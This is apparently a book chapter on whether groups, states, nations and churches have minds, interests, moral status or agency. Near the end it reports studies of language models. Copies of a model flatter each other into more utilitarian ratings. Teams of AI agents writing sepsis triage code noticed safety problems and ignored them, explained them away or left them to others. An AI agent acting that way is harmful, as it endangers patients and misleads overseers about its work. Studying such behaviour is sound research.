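In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a human-looking body with no brain. Radios connect its nerves to the billion people of China, and satellites display a letter showing the system's current state. Each person follows one simple rule, such as "if the letter is G and input 17 comes on, press output button 191 and change the letter to M". Together, they reproduce the way your brain turns inputs into outputs for an hour. Later versions often have each person imitate a single neuron.

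If someone pinches the body, it winces and complains just as you would, so a functionalist must conclude that it feels pain. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be this system, and therefore doubts functionalism. He sees no reason why the slowness of a billion people with radios should matter, since we might meet intelligent creatures so slow that we could follow their conversations only on time-lapse film.

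Block concedes that a brain also seems an unlikely source of feelings, in a passage that also appears in *The China Brain*, an abridged version of the paper. But he answers that we know brains can produce experience because we have them. He adds that people designed the Chinese system to mimic us, so we can explain its winces without supposing that it feels pain. This second argument doesn't count against consciousness in real countries, since nobody designed France to imitate a human being. The imagined system also has nothing to do with Chinese national life. If it were conscious, it would have experiences like yours for an hour, and its billion members might have no idea what those experiences were.

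### Is the United States conscious?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more willing to accept group consciousness. Materialists believe that people are conscious because the matter they consist of has the right organisation. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues as follows:

1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens who talked and behaved much as we do would also be conscious, even if their bodies worked very differently.
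3. Some of these aliens could have bodies scattered across space, or consist of many smaller animals.
4. So a scattered group can be conscious, and because rabbits are conscious, it need not be a very clever group.
5. The United States has the features that, according to materialists, make brains conscious.
6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports the third step with two invented species. The supersquids keep most of their brains in their thousand limbs, which they can detach and send across the sea. The limbs stay in constant contact through light signals. The antheads look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and no single insect knows anything about Shakespeare.

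For the fifth step, Schwitzgebel compares quantities of information. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with around 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and an eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what these cells register counts as information from other people, that also makes 10¹⁴ connections. This count is generous, since it could include the sight of a wall that a stranger painted years ago. But mice are conscious with fewer than 10⁸ neurons, and Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity is not enough, since otherwise a large download would be conscious. He therefore adds that the country pursues goals and monitors itself. It responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001, its army goes around mountains, and its Census Bureau counts its population.

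Schwitzgebel is not sure whether he has given a reason to believe the conclusion, a challenge to materialists to find a better theory, or a reason to distrust grand theories of the mind. In a blog post, *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers* (2014), he reports that about half of the materialist philosophers who replied to his emails did not rule out the conclusion.

Schwitzgebel's argument seems weakest where it moves from aliens to countries. We think rabbits are conscious largely because their brains resemble ours, and we would think the antheads are conscious because they talk about their experiences. We have neither kind of evidence for the United States, whose officials announce policies but never report what it is like to be the country. Schwitzgebel can reply that we would also consider an alien equivalent of a rabbit conscious, even though it has no neurons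 and cannot talk. But we would do so partly because it is related to aliens who do talk, and the United States has no such relatives.

### Conscious beings inside a conscious being

Other critics look for a principle that would exclude the United States. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, stipulated that no organism that can feel pain has parts that can separately feel pain. He wanted to avoid treating a swarm of bees as a single sufferer. In reply, Block imagined people smaller than electrons who fly spaceships in patterns that exactly imitate our kind of matter. You settle in their part of the universe and eat plants grown there, and after a few years your body consists mostly of their ships. Block thinks you would still feel pain, because your synapses work as before.

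Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, defends a narrower principle, which rules out consciousness in a group only if the group's conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle is ad hoc, may not exclude real groups, and makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on details inside its members.

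David Chalmers suggested a better-motivated reply, though he did not endorse it. Perhaps the United States is not conscious because its intelligence comes mostly from individual Americans and only slightly from how they interact. If two clever little people sat inside a mammoth's hump and steered the animal by talking to each other, we would credit them with the thinking and would not look for a third mind. Schwitzgebel replies that specialised parts of a rabbit's brain also do most of the processing needed to spot a snake before they pass on the result, and that 300 million people exchange far more information than two. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open how much interaction consciousness requires.

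### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, gives a numerical answer. It ties a system's level of consciousness to how much the parts of the system depend on one another. List uses a simplified version of the measure, called Φ (phi):

1. Divide the parts of the system into two sets, A and B.
2. Hold A's present state fixed, set B at random and measure how unpredictable A's next state becomes. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.
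3. Do the same with A and B reversed, and add the two results.
4. Try every possible division and find the one across which the two sides depend on each other least, allowing for their size. The total for that division is Φ.

Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. If we set one at random, the other's next position is as uncertain as a coin toss. The same is true in the other direction, so Φ is 2 bits. If each switch instead reverses its own position and ignores the other, Φ is 0. Two copying pairs that aren't connected to each other form a system of four switches with a Φ of 0, because we can divide the system between the pairs, although each pair still has a Φ of 2 bits.

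The theory fits some facts about the brain. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but does not seem to produce consciousness, and its wiring appears to be much less integrated. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex of someone who is awake, a complex pattern of activity spreads widely, but the response stays local or becomes uniform as consciousness fades. This is evidence that integration accompanies consciousness in brains, but it does not show that integration would produce consciousness in anything else. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a possible machine that would have a very high Φ despite doing only mechanical arithmetic.

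List can accept Aaronson's example, because his own argument requires only that a high Φ is necessary for much consciousness. He gives three reasons to think that a typical organisation has a low Φ. Its departments depend more on their own staff than on one another, like the unconnected pairs of switches. If a random process replaced some members of its board, the others would carry on in a fairly orderly way. And most of its information processing happens inside its members' heads. List concludes that an organisation's Φ is far below that of a mouse, so a company can be an agent with little or no consciousness.

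Nobody has calculated Φ for a company. The point about the board is doubtful, and the point about departments is stronger. Directors who responded sensibly to random proposals would behave in an orderly way, but what they did next would still depend on the proposals, and Φ measures that dependence.

Under Tononi's theory, when one integrated system lies inside another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. Since a person's brain is presumably more integrated than any organisation, this rule would exclude group consciousness even if organisations had a substantial Φ. But Schwitzgebel points out that if an election with enough ballot questions became more integrated than a brain, a single extra postal vote could make every voter lose consciousness without changing how any of them behaved. List's other arguments do not depend on this rule.

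If the theory is wrong, organised groups are still agents, because List's conditions for agency do not include experience. Whether they are conscious then depends on which rival theory is right.

| What makes a system conscious | Could an organised group be conscious? |
|---|---|
| Acting on beliefs and goals | Yes, but so perhaps could a thermostat |
| Representing its own mental states | Yes, if it keeps track of its own beliefs and aims |
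| A central exchange that spreads information to specialised parts (global workspace theory) | Yes, if its communications work in this way |
| Activity in a living brain | No |
| Highly integrated information | Hardly at all |

List objects to each of the rival theories. For example, he doubts that global workspace theory explains experience and not just awareness. But his case against group consciousness depends on the theory behind it being right, which he acknowledges by calling the case tentative and conditional.

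### What people can owe to an organisation

List and Pettit hold organisations responsible for what they do but would give them fewer rights than people. Critics, including Briggs (2012) in *The normative standing of group agents*, questioned this asymmetry because List and Pettit treat both as agents in the same sense. List answers that only beings capable of experience matter for their own sake. On this view, a company may have a right to make contracts, but only because this serves individuals, and its right to spend money on political campaigns must be justified in the same way. McMahon (1995), in *The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations*, defends a stricter individualism, on which only individual humans can have rights or duties, even if the best social science treats organisations as persons.

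One could instead base moral status on agency, which groups can have without feeling anything. Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, object that this would give organisations too many rights. On this view, Goldman Sachs would have a claim to vote, and Standard Oil would have had a right to life when the American authorities wanted to break it up.

Yet we do seem to owe organisations something. Suppose you promise the University of Oxford that you will set up a degree programme, or an orphanage that gave you a happy childhood runs out of money and asks for help. It seems wrong to break the promise or ignore the request. You seem to owe these things to more than the individuals who accepted the promise or looked after you. You would still have to deliver the programme if everyone who accepted your promise had left, and you couldn't repay the orphanage just by sending flowers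 to each of its employees.

Lovett and Riedener explain this by individuals' interest in taking part in successful group agency. Running a university or an orphanage well together is good for people, and breaking a promise to the university makes that harder for its present members. They conclude that we should treat organisations in some ways as if they had moral status, but that this status is "merely apparent" and our duties are all to the members. On their view, organisations have no welfare because welfare requires consciousness, and they cite List for the claim that organisations lack it. Their position therefore depends partly on the unsettled question of whether groups can be conscious.

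Their explanation does not cover every case. They hold that taking part is good only for people who do it willingly and endorse it. If everyone at the university worked there reluctantly and only for the pay, nobody would have this interest, but your promise would still seem to bind you. The reason would have to lie in other people's interests, such as those of the students.

Applied to states, the view favours democracies. Citizens who vote, petition and protest take part in what their state does, so breaking a promise to the state can wrong them. Lovett and Riedener argue that most subjects of an autocracy take no such part in its decisions, and that the officials who take part have no legitimate interest in its success. If so, outsiders would not have to respect a government's declared values merely because they are the government's.

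In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins suggests how groups could have a few rights of their own. Suppose a university falls in the international rankings. A lecturer who doesn't personally care about rankings may still feel humiliated when she acts in her role and adopts the university's point of view. Collins argues that this humiliation belongs to the university, even though the lecturer is the one who feels it, and that it could give the university a right against gratuitous shaming. The humiliation would not give the university a right to vote, which depends on human dignity and equality.

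But Collins accepts that there is only one feeling here, and the lecturer is the one who suffers. Attributing her humiliation to the university adds no suffering. If suffering is the reason not to shame the university, protecting the lecturer already takes that suffering into account.

### Group interests and shared interests

The survival of a language illustrates the difference between an interest of a group and an interest that its members share. If a language has 5,000 speakers, each of them may want to talk to their grandchildren in it, understand the old songs and live among people who get the jokes. These are shared interests. No speaker can satisfy them alone, but if the language dies, the individual speakers are the ones who are worse off.

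A group's own interests would be distinct from those of its members. Suppose that over three generations the speakers of a language all freely switch to a neighbouring one, nobody regrets it, and their lives go just as well as before. If the language community has its own interest in keeping the language, the switch has harmed it without harming any person. Lovett and Riedener define an interest as something whose satisfaction improves the welfare of whoever has it, so the community could have such an interest only if it had a welfare of its own. Language communities are even less likely to have one than companies are, because most have no procedures for forming beliefs or goals. A language academy does have such procedures, and it may aim to save the language. But an agent can fail to achieve a goal without being harmed, as a thermostat does when an open window keeps the room cold.

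One can still think the world has lost something. Lovett and Riedener allow that the *Mona Lisa* is valuable in itself without being good for anyone, and a language could be valuable in the same way. That would give everyone a reason to preserve it, including people outside the community.

The distinction matters most when members disagree. Some parents may want their children taught in the majority language so that they can find work, while their neighbours want a school that keeps the old language alive. If there are only shared interests, a fair decision has to weigh the parents' wishes against the neighbours'. If the community also had its own interest in survival, that interest would count against the parents too, and could do so even if all their neighbours agreed with them.

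## Do people judge right and wrong differently in groups?

Even a group with no mind or interests of its own may change how its members judge right and wrong. Psychologists can test this by asking people the same moral question individually and in a group, whereas Le Bon could only guess how the French nobles of 1789 would have judged alone.

### Moral dilemmas, alone and together

Most of these experiments use dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule benefits more people than it harms, such as killing one person to save five. A utilitarian approves of whatever does the most good overall, while a deontologist holds that some rules bind us even when breaking them would do more good. The term "utilitarian boost" means that groups are more willing than individuals to accept harm to a few for the benefit of many.

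In *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas* (Curşeu, Fodor and colleagues, 2020), 221 people decided ten dilemmas alone and then in small groups. The groups made more utilitarian choices. But the researchers did not ask for private opinions afterwards, so they could not tell whether the discussion had persuaded anyone.

In the first experiment of *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022), 73 people in 16 groups of four or five read 16 scenarios alone and rated the main character's decision in each from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). Each group then discussed eight of the scenarios for three minutes each and agreed on a rating. Finally, everyone rated all 16 again in private. Half the scenarios were classic dilemmas about killing, and the rest were closer to ordinary life. In one of these, a journalist ignores evidence that a foreign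 government ordered a murder, because publishing it would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs.

The character always broke a rule to benefit more people, so a higher rating was more utilitarian. The groups' agreed ratings averaged 4.25, compared with about 4.0 for the private ratings before discussion. This modest shift is equivalent to raising the odds of a higher rating by about 45 per cent. Private ratings after discussion were no different from those before it. Ratings of the undiscussed scenarios did not rise either, so the groups' higher ratings did not come merely from reading a scenario twice.

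The researchers favoured the explanation that people became more utilitarian in groups because sharing a decision relieves the stress of approving something unpleasant. This relief would end when people were alone again, which fits the finding that the change did not last. The researchers also considered two other explanations. If people had wanted to look virtuous, they should have become less utilitarian in groups, since in earlier experiments people gave less utilitarian answers when someone was watching them. If discussion had improved their reasoning, the change should have lasted.

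A second experiment tested whether lower anxiety explains why people are more utilitarian in groups. Another 70 people met by video call and filled in an anxiety questionnaire at each stage. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021), a dissertation that includes both experiments, reports average ratings of 3.87 before discussion, 4.11 in the group and 4.01 in private afterwards, where higher ratings were more utilitarian. As predicted, people were less anxious after the group stage than before it. But they were even less anxious after the final private ratings, so those ratings should have been the highest if lower anxiety made people more utilitarian.

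### Whose judgement is the consensus?

In the first experiment, people agreed to group ratings that were more utilitarian than their private opinions before or after the discussion. A summative account could have described the group's verdict if the discussion had persuaded the members, because the verdict would then have matched what they thought. The result instead resembles Gilbert's joint acceptance, in which members together accept a view they may not privately hold.

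The verdict still tended to follow what most members had thought beforehand, and on average it was less utilitarian than the opinion of the group's most utilitarian member (4.25 against 4.76). Suppose five people privately rate a decision 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the person who chose 2 gives way and the group settles on 5, its verdict is above the average of 4, but one member already held that opinion. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami accept that the agreed ratings may have been compromises rather than real agreement.

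In the second experiment, the group ratings were not reliably higher than the private ratings that followed, which also makes the gap between them less certain. The evidence that people agree to something they do not privately accept therefore comes mainly from 16 groups that had three minutes for each scenario. Even if the gap is real, these groups did not have to act on their verdicts or keep them consistent from one scenario to the next. They reached joint judgements without forming a lasting standard of their own.

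### Consequences, norms and inaction

A person who approves of killing one to save five may care a lot about saving the five, care little about the rule against killing, or prefer doing something to doing nothing. Answers to the usual dilemmas don't show which of these motives is responsible. The CNI model, which Gawronski and Ng (2024) describe in *Beyond Trolleyology*, estimates them separately as sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*).

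The model treats an answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability *C*, the consequences settle it. If they do not, the norm settles it with probability *N*. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability *I* and action otherwise. When a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, the probability of choosing to act is therefore

*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

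Researchers need four versions of each dilemma to estimate the three quantities. Suppose a patient has a contagious disease. In two versions, a doctor decides whether to kill the patient, which a norm forbids. In the other two, the doctor decides whether to stop someone else from killing the patient, which a norm requires. Within each pair, the patient's death would save many lives in one version and only spare other people a mild illness in the other. The table uses invented numbers to show how often people would choose to act. The column for individuals has *C* = .20, *N* = .50 and *I* = .50, and each of the other columns changes one of these values.

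| What the doctor could do | Individuals | *C* rises to .33 | *N* falls to .25 | *I* falls to .25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the patient to save many lives | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Kill the patient to prevent a mild illness | 20% | 17% | 30% | 30% |
| Stop a killing that would prevent a mild illness | 80% | 83% | 70% | 90% |
| Stop a killing that would save many lives | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

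The top row is the usual kind of dilemma, where all three changes produce the same increase. Only the other rows distinguish the changes. For example, people who cared less about norms would also be more willing to kill for a trivial benefit, while people who cared more about consequences would be less willing.

*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (Rokosz, Białek and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare groups with individuals. Groups were more sensitive to consequences, but they cared about norms just as much and had the same general preference for inaction. This counts against the stress explanation, because if being in a group eased the discomfort of breaking a rule, groups should have cared less about norms or been more willing to act. Perhaps someone in a group usually points out how many lives are at stake, and people give this less weight when they are alone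 again. That would fit both sets of results, but neither study tested it.

*Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) is one critique of the model. The model's estimates are hard to interpret unless participants agree with the researchers about which outcome is better and what the norm requires. Someone who thinks that killing the patient would destroy public trust in doctors may refuse because of the consequences, but the model will count her refusal as respect for a norm or a preference for inaction.

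### Why groups compete more than individuals

Nobody in these experiments stood to gain from the verdict. Groups behave differently when their own money is at stake, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two sides each choose to cooperate or compete without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each side earns in pounds, with A's payment first.

| | B cooperates | B competes |
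|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A competes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Psychologists call a game mixed-motive when the two sides have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. In one such game, sides A and B get £3 each if both cooperate and £2 each if both compete, but each side earns £1 more by competing, whatever the other does. Researchers run the game between two individuals and between two groups, whose members confer and each receive the same amount as an individual player would.

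Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons of this kind and found that groups generally competed more than individuals did. They attributed the difference to greater fear and greed. In the table, fear is the wish to avoid getting £1 if the other side competes, and people may expect a group to be more aggressive than a single person. Greed is the wish to get £4 instead of £3. Group members can encourage this in one another, and each can see it as loyalty to the others. Experimenters can separate the two motives by letting a side withdraw for a safe, middling payment. A side that is only afraid should withdraw, while a greedy one should still compete.

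The difference between groups and individuals was larger under four conditions:

- The conflict of interest was severe, as it would be if a side that competed against a cooperator won £8 and the cooperator lost £3.
- The two sides could communicate freely, perhaps because individuals use the chance to build trust and groups are more suspicious.
- The members of each group had to make a joint decision instead of choosing separately.
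- The opponent did not simply repay cooperation with cooperation and competition with competition. Against an opponent who does, greed soon stops paying and cooperation is less risky.

Later work suggests that a group's competitiveness can change. In *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games* (2016), the economists John Kagel and Peter McGee had pairs and individuals play the game repeatedly. The pairs cooperated less at first, as the earlier research would predict, but soon cooperated more than the individuals did. In their conversations, the pairs worked out that cooperation would earn them more.

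Discussion may make people attend more to outcomes, which could explain why groups look more selfish in games but more concerned for the general good in moral dilemmas (the utilitarian boost). In a dilemma about strangers, the outcome is the number of people who benefit, while in a game it is the group's own earnings. This explanation is speculative, because different researchers studied the two effects with different tasks, but it would also explain why Kagel and McGee's pairs changed their behaviour once cooperation paid.

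### Language models that deliberate together

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) repeated the dilemma experiments with six language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model first rated dilemmas alone. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. Afterward, each copy gave a private rating.

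In personal dilemmas, which involve harming someone directly, such as by pushing one person to their death to save five, the models gave more utilitarian ratings in groups. Being in a group raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80 per cent, with no reliable difference between pairs and triads. All six models showed the effect, although GPT-4.1 showed it only in triads. Ratings did not shift significantly in impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, as when someone flips a switch. The researchers' conference poster reports an effect of −0.02 for these dilemmas, on a scale where the personal effect was about 0.6.

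One of the published discussions shows how ratings can climb. Two copies of a model consider a parent who must hand over one child for a fatal experiment or lose both. The first rating is 2. Each copy then praises the other's reasoning, adds a consideration such as coercion or "moral resilience", and often raises the score, until both settle on 6. Their private ratings afterwards are 7 and 6. This is only one example, and "private" means something different for a model, because it still has the whole discussion in its input when it produces the final rating and so never judges the case afresh.

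The reasons for the shift also seem to differ from those in people. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues gave six language models dilemmas designed for the CNI model. When they pooled the results, ratings rose significantly in groups for only one type of dilemma, in which the action did the most good and broke no norm. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in human groups. But the models differed widely. In groups, GPT-4.1 gave higher ratings to breaking a norm when doing so had the best consequences. Llama 3.3 gave higher ratings to many beneficial actions, but also to some with worse outcomes. On a separate questionnaire, the models' pooled answers became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. The comparison with human groups is only approximate, because the researchers report changes in ratings for each type of dilemma, not estimates of *C*, *N*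 and *I*.

The results show that a group can shift toward more utilitarian judgments even when its members begin as identical copies, so the shift does not require a mix of personalities or one member who was more utilitarian from the start.

### Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams

A group can also act worse than its members would alone, even if no one's moral opinions change. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others could help too. Each person feels less responsible when several could act, which is called diffusion of responsibility. Other people seem to partly accept shared responsibility as an excuse. In further experiments in her dissertation, Keshmirian found that people want to punish someone less for a harm done jointly with others than for the same harm done alone.

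*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) looked for the same effect in AI agents, language models that can use software and carry out tasks on their own. It compared one agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that is fatal in this task if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

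Teams generally made less safe choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 5 points and 1 point for the remaining two. In another task, the agents recommended news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. How a model behaved alone was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

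Judging from the agents' records, this may be because a single agent was more likely to test the whole sepsis program, notice that it would miss patients and try to fix it. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work, and when they noticed a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the five models, single agents' programs scored about 24 points higher for safety than teams' programs. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points. The link was much weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

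This analysis alone cannot prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, because teams that fail to test their program may differ in other ways too. The researchers got better evidence by changing how the teams were set up. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. Appointing one agent to take charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, often helped. The most reliable remedy combined this with a written statement of the safety requirements. The statement seems to have worked differently, by making agents more cautious in their own part of the work but no more likely to test the whole program.

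These teams resemble Rio Tinto before the destruction at Juukan Gorge, when staff who knew about the rock shelters had no clear way to stop the blast. In both cases, how the organisation divided work affected what it did about a moral problem, but this does not mean that the organisation had different values from its members.

### Interaction without a group mind

None of these effects requires a mind beyond those of the members, so all of them are compatible with Allport's view. Researchers can read every message in the AI teams and trace how a problem went unaddressed. The explanation has to include how the group is organised, such as who may change which part of a program, but it doesn't have to include any thoughts of the group itself.

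The shifts also differ from voting paradoxes. The voting rule produced the ethics committee's surprising verdict without any member changing their opinion, whereas people in the dilemma experiments gave different answers when they had to agree.

How group discussion shifts moral judgment, and for how long, depends on the question and the procedure, so it would be a mistake to infer that groups have one characteristic morality, whether utilitarian or selfish. When Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021) had people discuss how to divide resources, the discussion drew their attention to whoever would be worst off, which is a different concern from producing the greatest total benefit. This change lasted after the discussion ended.

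For the same reason, the experiments are weak evidence about whole populations, most of whose members never have to agree on an answer. A survey of residents' private opinions could therefore differ from the verdict a citizens' assembly in the same country agrees on after discussion, even if the assembly's members were a perfect sample of the population.

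## Are nations and cultures agents?

Pettit observes that the Irish and the Catholics are groups in the ordinary sense, whereas states and churches are group agents. The Irish state has a cabinet, a budget and a foreign policy. The Irish include its citizens and also many people in Belfast and Boston, and nobody has the authority to decide for all of them. A population can therefore contain a group agent, or be governed by one, without being an agent itself.

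### States

A state easily meets List's three conditions for agency. It bases decisions on reports from its diplomats, statisticians and intelligence services, it writes its goals into laws and budgets, and it has soldiers, tax collectors and judges to carry them out. It can also keep to a purpose when its members change, as Pettit requires. Britain, for example, finished repaying a 1946 loan from the United States in December 2006, long after the ministers who negotiated it had died.

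Scholars of international relations often write about what states want and believe, but when pressed, most say that states only behave *as if* they were persons. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, finds this puzzling because a mere fiction should not be so useful. He argues that if theories that attribute purposes to states work well, it would be a miracle if states had none. This argument is close to List's and can be no stronger than the theories' record, which is mixed. For example, few of these scholars expected the Soviet Union to collapse when it did.

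Wendt also gathers objections to the idea that a state's intentions are just those of its citizens. He argues that we cannot say who the citizens are without mentioning the state, that no individual can intend to wage a war because no individual controls one, and that the American intention to invade Iraq did not depend on exactly which people held it. The objection about control is weak, because on Bratman's account a soldier can intend that *we* win the war while doing a small part of the fighting. The objection that the people are replaceable is stronger, and it also supported treating the carmaker as an agent.

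Wendt does not claim that states are full persons, which would also have to be living organisms and have experiences. He concludes that, if everything is ultimately physical, a state is at most like a beehive and cannot be conscious. The reply *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005) questions whether any real state is the perfect corporate agent Wendt describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect. But group agency comes in degrees, so a badly coordinated state can still be an agent.

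Recognition by other states is separate from agency. Wendt contrasts Taiwan, which governs itself although most states do not recognise it, with Somalia, which in 2004 had recognition but no effective government. A seat at the United Nations is therefore poor evidence of agency. Holding a state to its debts does not require a theory of group minds either. According to *Moral Agents and Legal Persons*, international lawyers mostly treat the state as a legal person that acts through individuals, much as a client acts through a lawyer.

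### Is the state its people?

In April 2017 the United States dropped its most powerful non-nuclear bomb on a site in Afghanistan. Collins and Lawford-Smith, in *We the People*, ask whether American voters were part of the agent that did this. One of them thinks that in liberal democracies the voters usually are part of the state, and the other thinks they usually are not. They argue both sides on three points:

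- Control. Officials decide which wars to consider and which to fight, but they know that voters can remove them. A newspaper editor has similar control over reporters without writing the articles. The opposing argument is that this control is too indirect, since it works through officials' guesses about what voters want.
- Unity. Voters have few goals in common, and a goal such as avoiding annihilation is too general to unite them. A common procedure might do so, provided it makes people exchange reasons and does not just count their votes.
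- Influence. One vote almost never changes what a state does. A citizen might still have influence if others would have changed their minds on hearing a good argument from her, but members of a minority that the majority always ignores lack even this.

Collins and Lawford-Smith agree that whether voters are part of the state depends on how much discretion officials have and how far citizens deliberate, and that in Switzerland voters are part of it. The Swiss hold referendums or elections every three months, and their 26 cantons and some 2,300 communes hold much power. In the citizens' assembly of the canton of Glarus, one very good speech substantially improves the chances of a challenge to the authorities.

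The Swiss electorate is not a nation or a culture in Herder's sense, since Switzerland has four national languages. Collins and Lawford-Smith define "the people" as everyone who may vote and has basic liberties. In many states this excludes children, prisoners and citizens living abroad, and includes some long-term residents who are not citizens. A state could therefore be identical with its electorate and still not correspond to any one cultural group.

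### Citizens' share of responsibility

Holly Lawford-Smith argues in *Not in Their Name* (2019) that ordinary citizens are not to blame for what a democratic state does, because they are not part of it. On her view, the state consists of government institutions and their employees, about 300,000 people in Australia. If citizens made the state's decisions in regular referendums, the state would be tied to majority votes and could not keep its policies consistent, as the discursive dilemma illustrates. If citizens only play small parts in maintaining the state, they are too loosely connected to weigh moral reasons and control what they do together. State employees share the blame in proportion to their role, and even a postal clerk has a little.

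Avia Pasternak objects that a state could have a core of decision-makers and a wider circle of members. Taxpayers seem to contribute to a state's policies much as the postal clerk does. Lawford-Smith answers that the clerk chose the job, while citizens usually have no choice about paying taxes.

In *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?*, Pasternak (2021) argues that citizens who vote, pay taxes and obey the law are acting together to support their state. They should therefore help repair the wrongs it does, even those caused by policies they opposed. This applies even if they did not choose their citizenship, just as people accept duties to families they did not choose, but not if they experience citizenship as forced on them. Pasternak therefore exempts most Iraqis from responsibility for the 1990 invasion of Kuwait. Many served in the army or attended rallies, but repression was so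 severe that nobody could infer willing support from this, so Pasternak considers it unjust to have burdened them with the compensation.

In a review of Pasternak's book on this view, Collins explains that a citizen's participation is genuine if she would continue even if she could stop without unreasonable hardship. Pasternak infers that this is very common in democracies from surveys in which most people say they feel attached to their country. Collins doubts the inference, since someone can feel strongly attached to a country that she regards as her fate and would leave if she could. Pasternak also recognises exceptions within democracies, including many Scots, Catalans, Québécois and African Americans.

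The two positions are partly compatible, because Lawford-Smith discusses blame and Pasternak discusses who should pay. On either account, we can't infer citizens' moral views from their state's actions, because Lawford-Smith places most citizens outside the agent that acts, and Pasternak includes citizens who disagree with what it does. A pacifist whose taxes pay for a war may owe something to its victims even though she thinks the war was wrong.

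### Nations without a state

Collins (2019), in *The Tripartite Model*, sorts groups into three kinds to determine which can have moral duties. A *collective* has a procedure for making decisions that can take moral considerations into account. The United Kingdom is a collective, and so are three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on lunch. A *coalition* has no such procedure, but its members openly share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it, like conservatives in Britain and the United States. Any other set of agents is a *combination*. Collins's example is the "international community", whose member states have different values and goals.

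Collins argues in *Precis of Group Duties* that nothing can have a duty unless it can make a decision, so the only groups with duties of their own are collectives, which can make decisions as a group. When a columnist writes that conservatives have a duty to defend democracy, this can mean at most that each conservative should act with that aim, in response to what the others do.

On this classification, the Kurds are a combination. Kurds who want an independent Kurdistan may form a coalition, but others would prefer autonomy within an existing state. Kurdish collectives include political parties and the Kurdistan Regional Government in northern Iraq. In 2017 that government held a referendum in which about 93 per cent of voters chose independence. It would be wrong to say that the Kurdish nation chose independence, because the Kurds of Turkey, Iran and Syria, who greatly outnumber those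 of Iraq, had no vote. Kurdish collectives have also disagreed with each other, and the two main Kurdish parties in Iraq fought a civil war in the 1990s.

Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, objects that three categories are too rigid for real groups. Collins accepts that there are borderline cases. A protest movement can begin as a combination and gradually become a coalition and then a collective, with no identifiable moment of change. National movements often develop this way. But the resulting collective is the movement or the state it founds, not the nation, which still includes people who never joined.

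### A church and its followers

The Catholic Church has an unusually explicit procedure for settling its doctrine. Most members of the commission advising Pope Paul VI on artificial contraception favoured relaxing the Church's ban, but in 1968 he kept it, partly because their proposals conflicted with what the Church had always taught. Most Catholics in the United States and several Latin American countries now tell pollsters that the Church should allow contraception.

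Although Paul VI alone had the authority to decide, he reasoned from commitments that earlier popes had made, much as the directors of the imaginary company Acme reason from its commitments. The ban is therefore better evidence of the Church's moral logic than of his own, though it is poor evidence of what Catholics believe.

Many religious traditions have no comparable authority. No office in Sunni Islam can issue rulings that bind all Sunni Muslims, so two scholars can give opposite answers to a moral question and each have followers. Some Sunni organisations hold definite positions, but none can set a position for Sunni Islam as a whole.

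### Cultures without a central body

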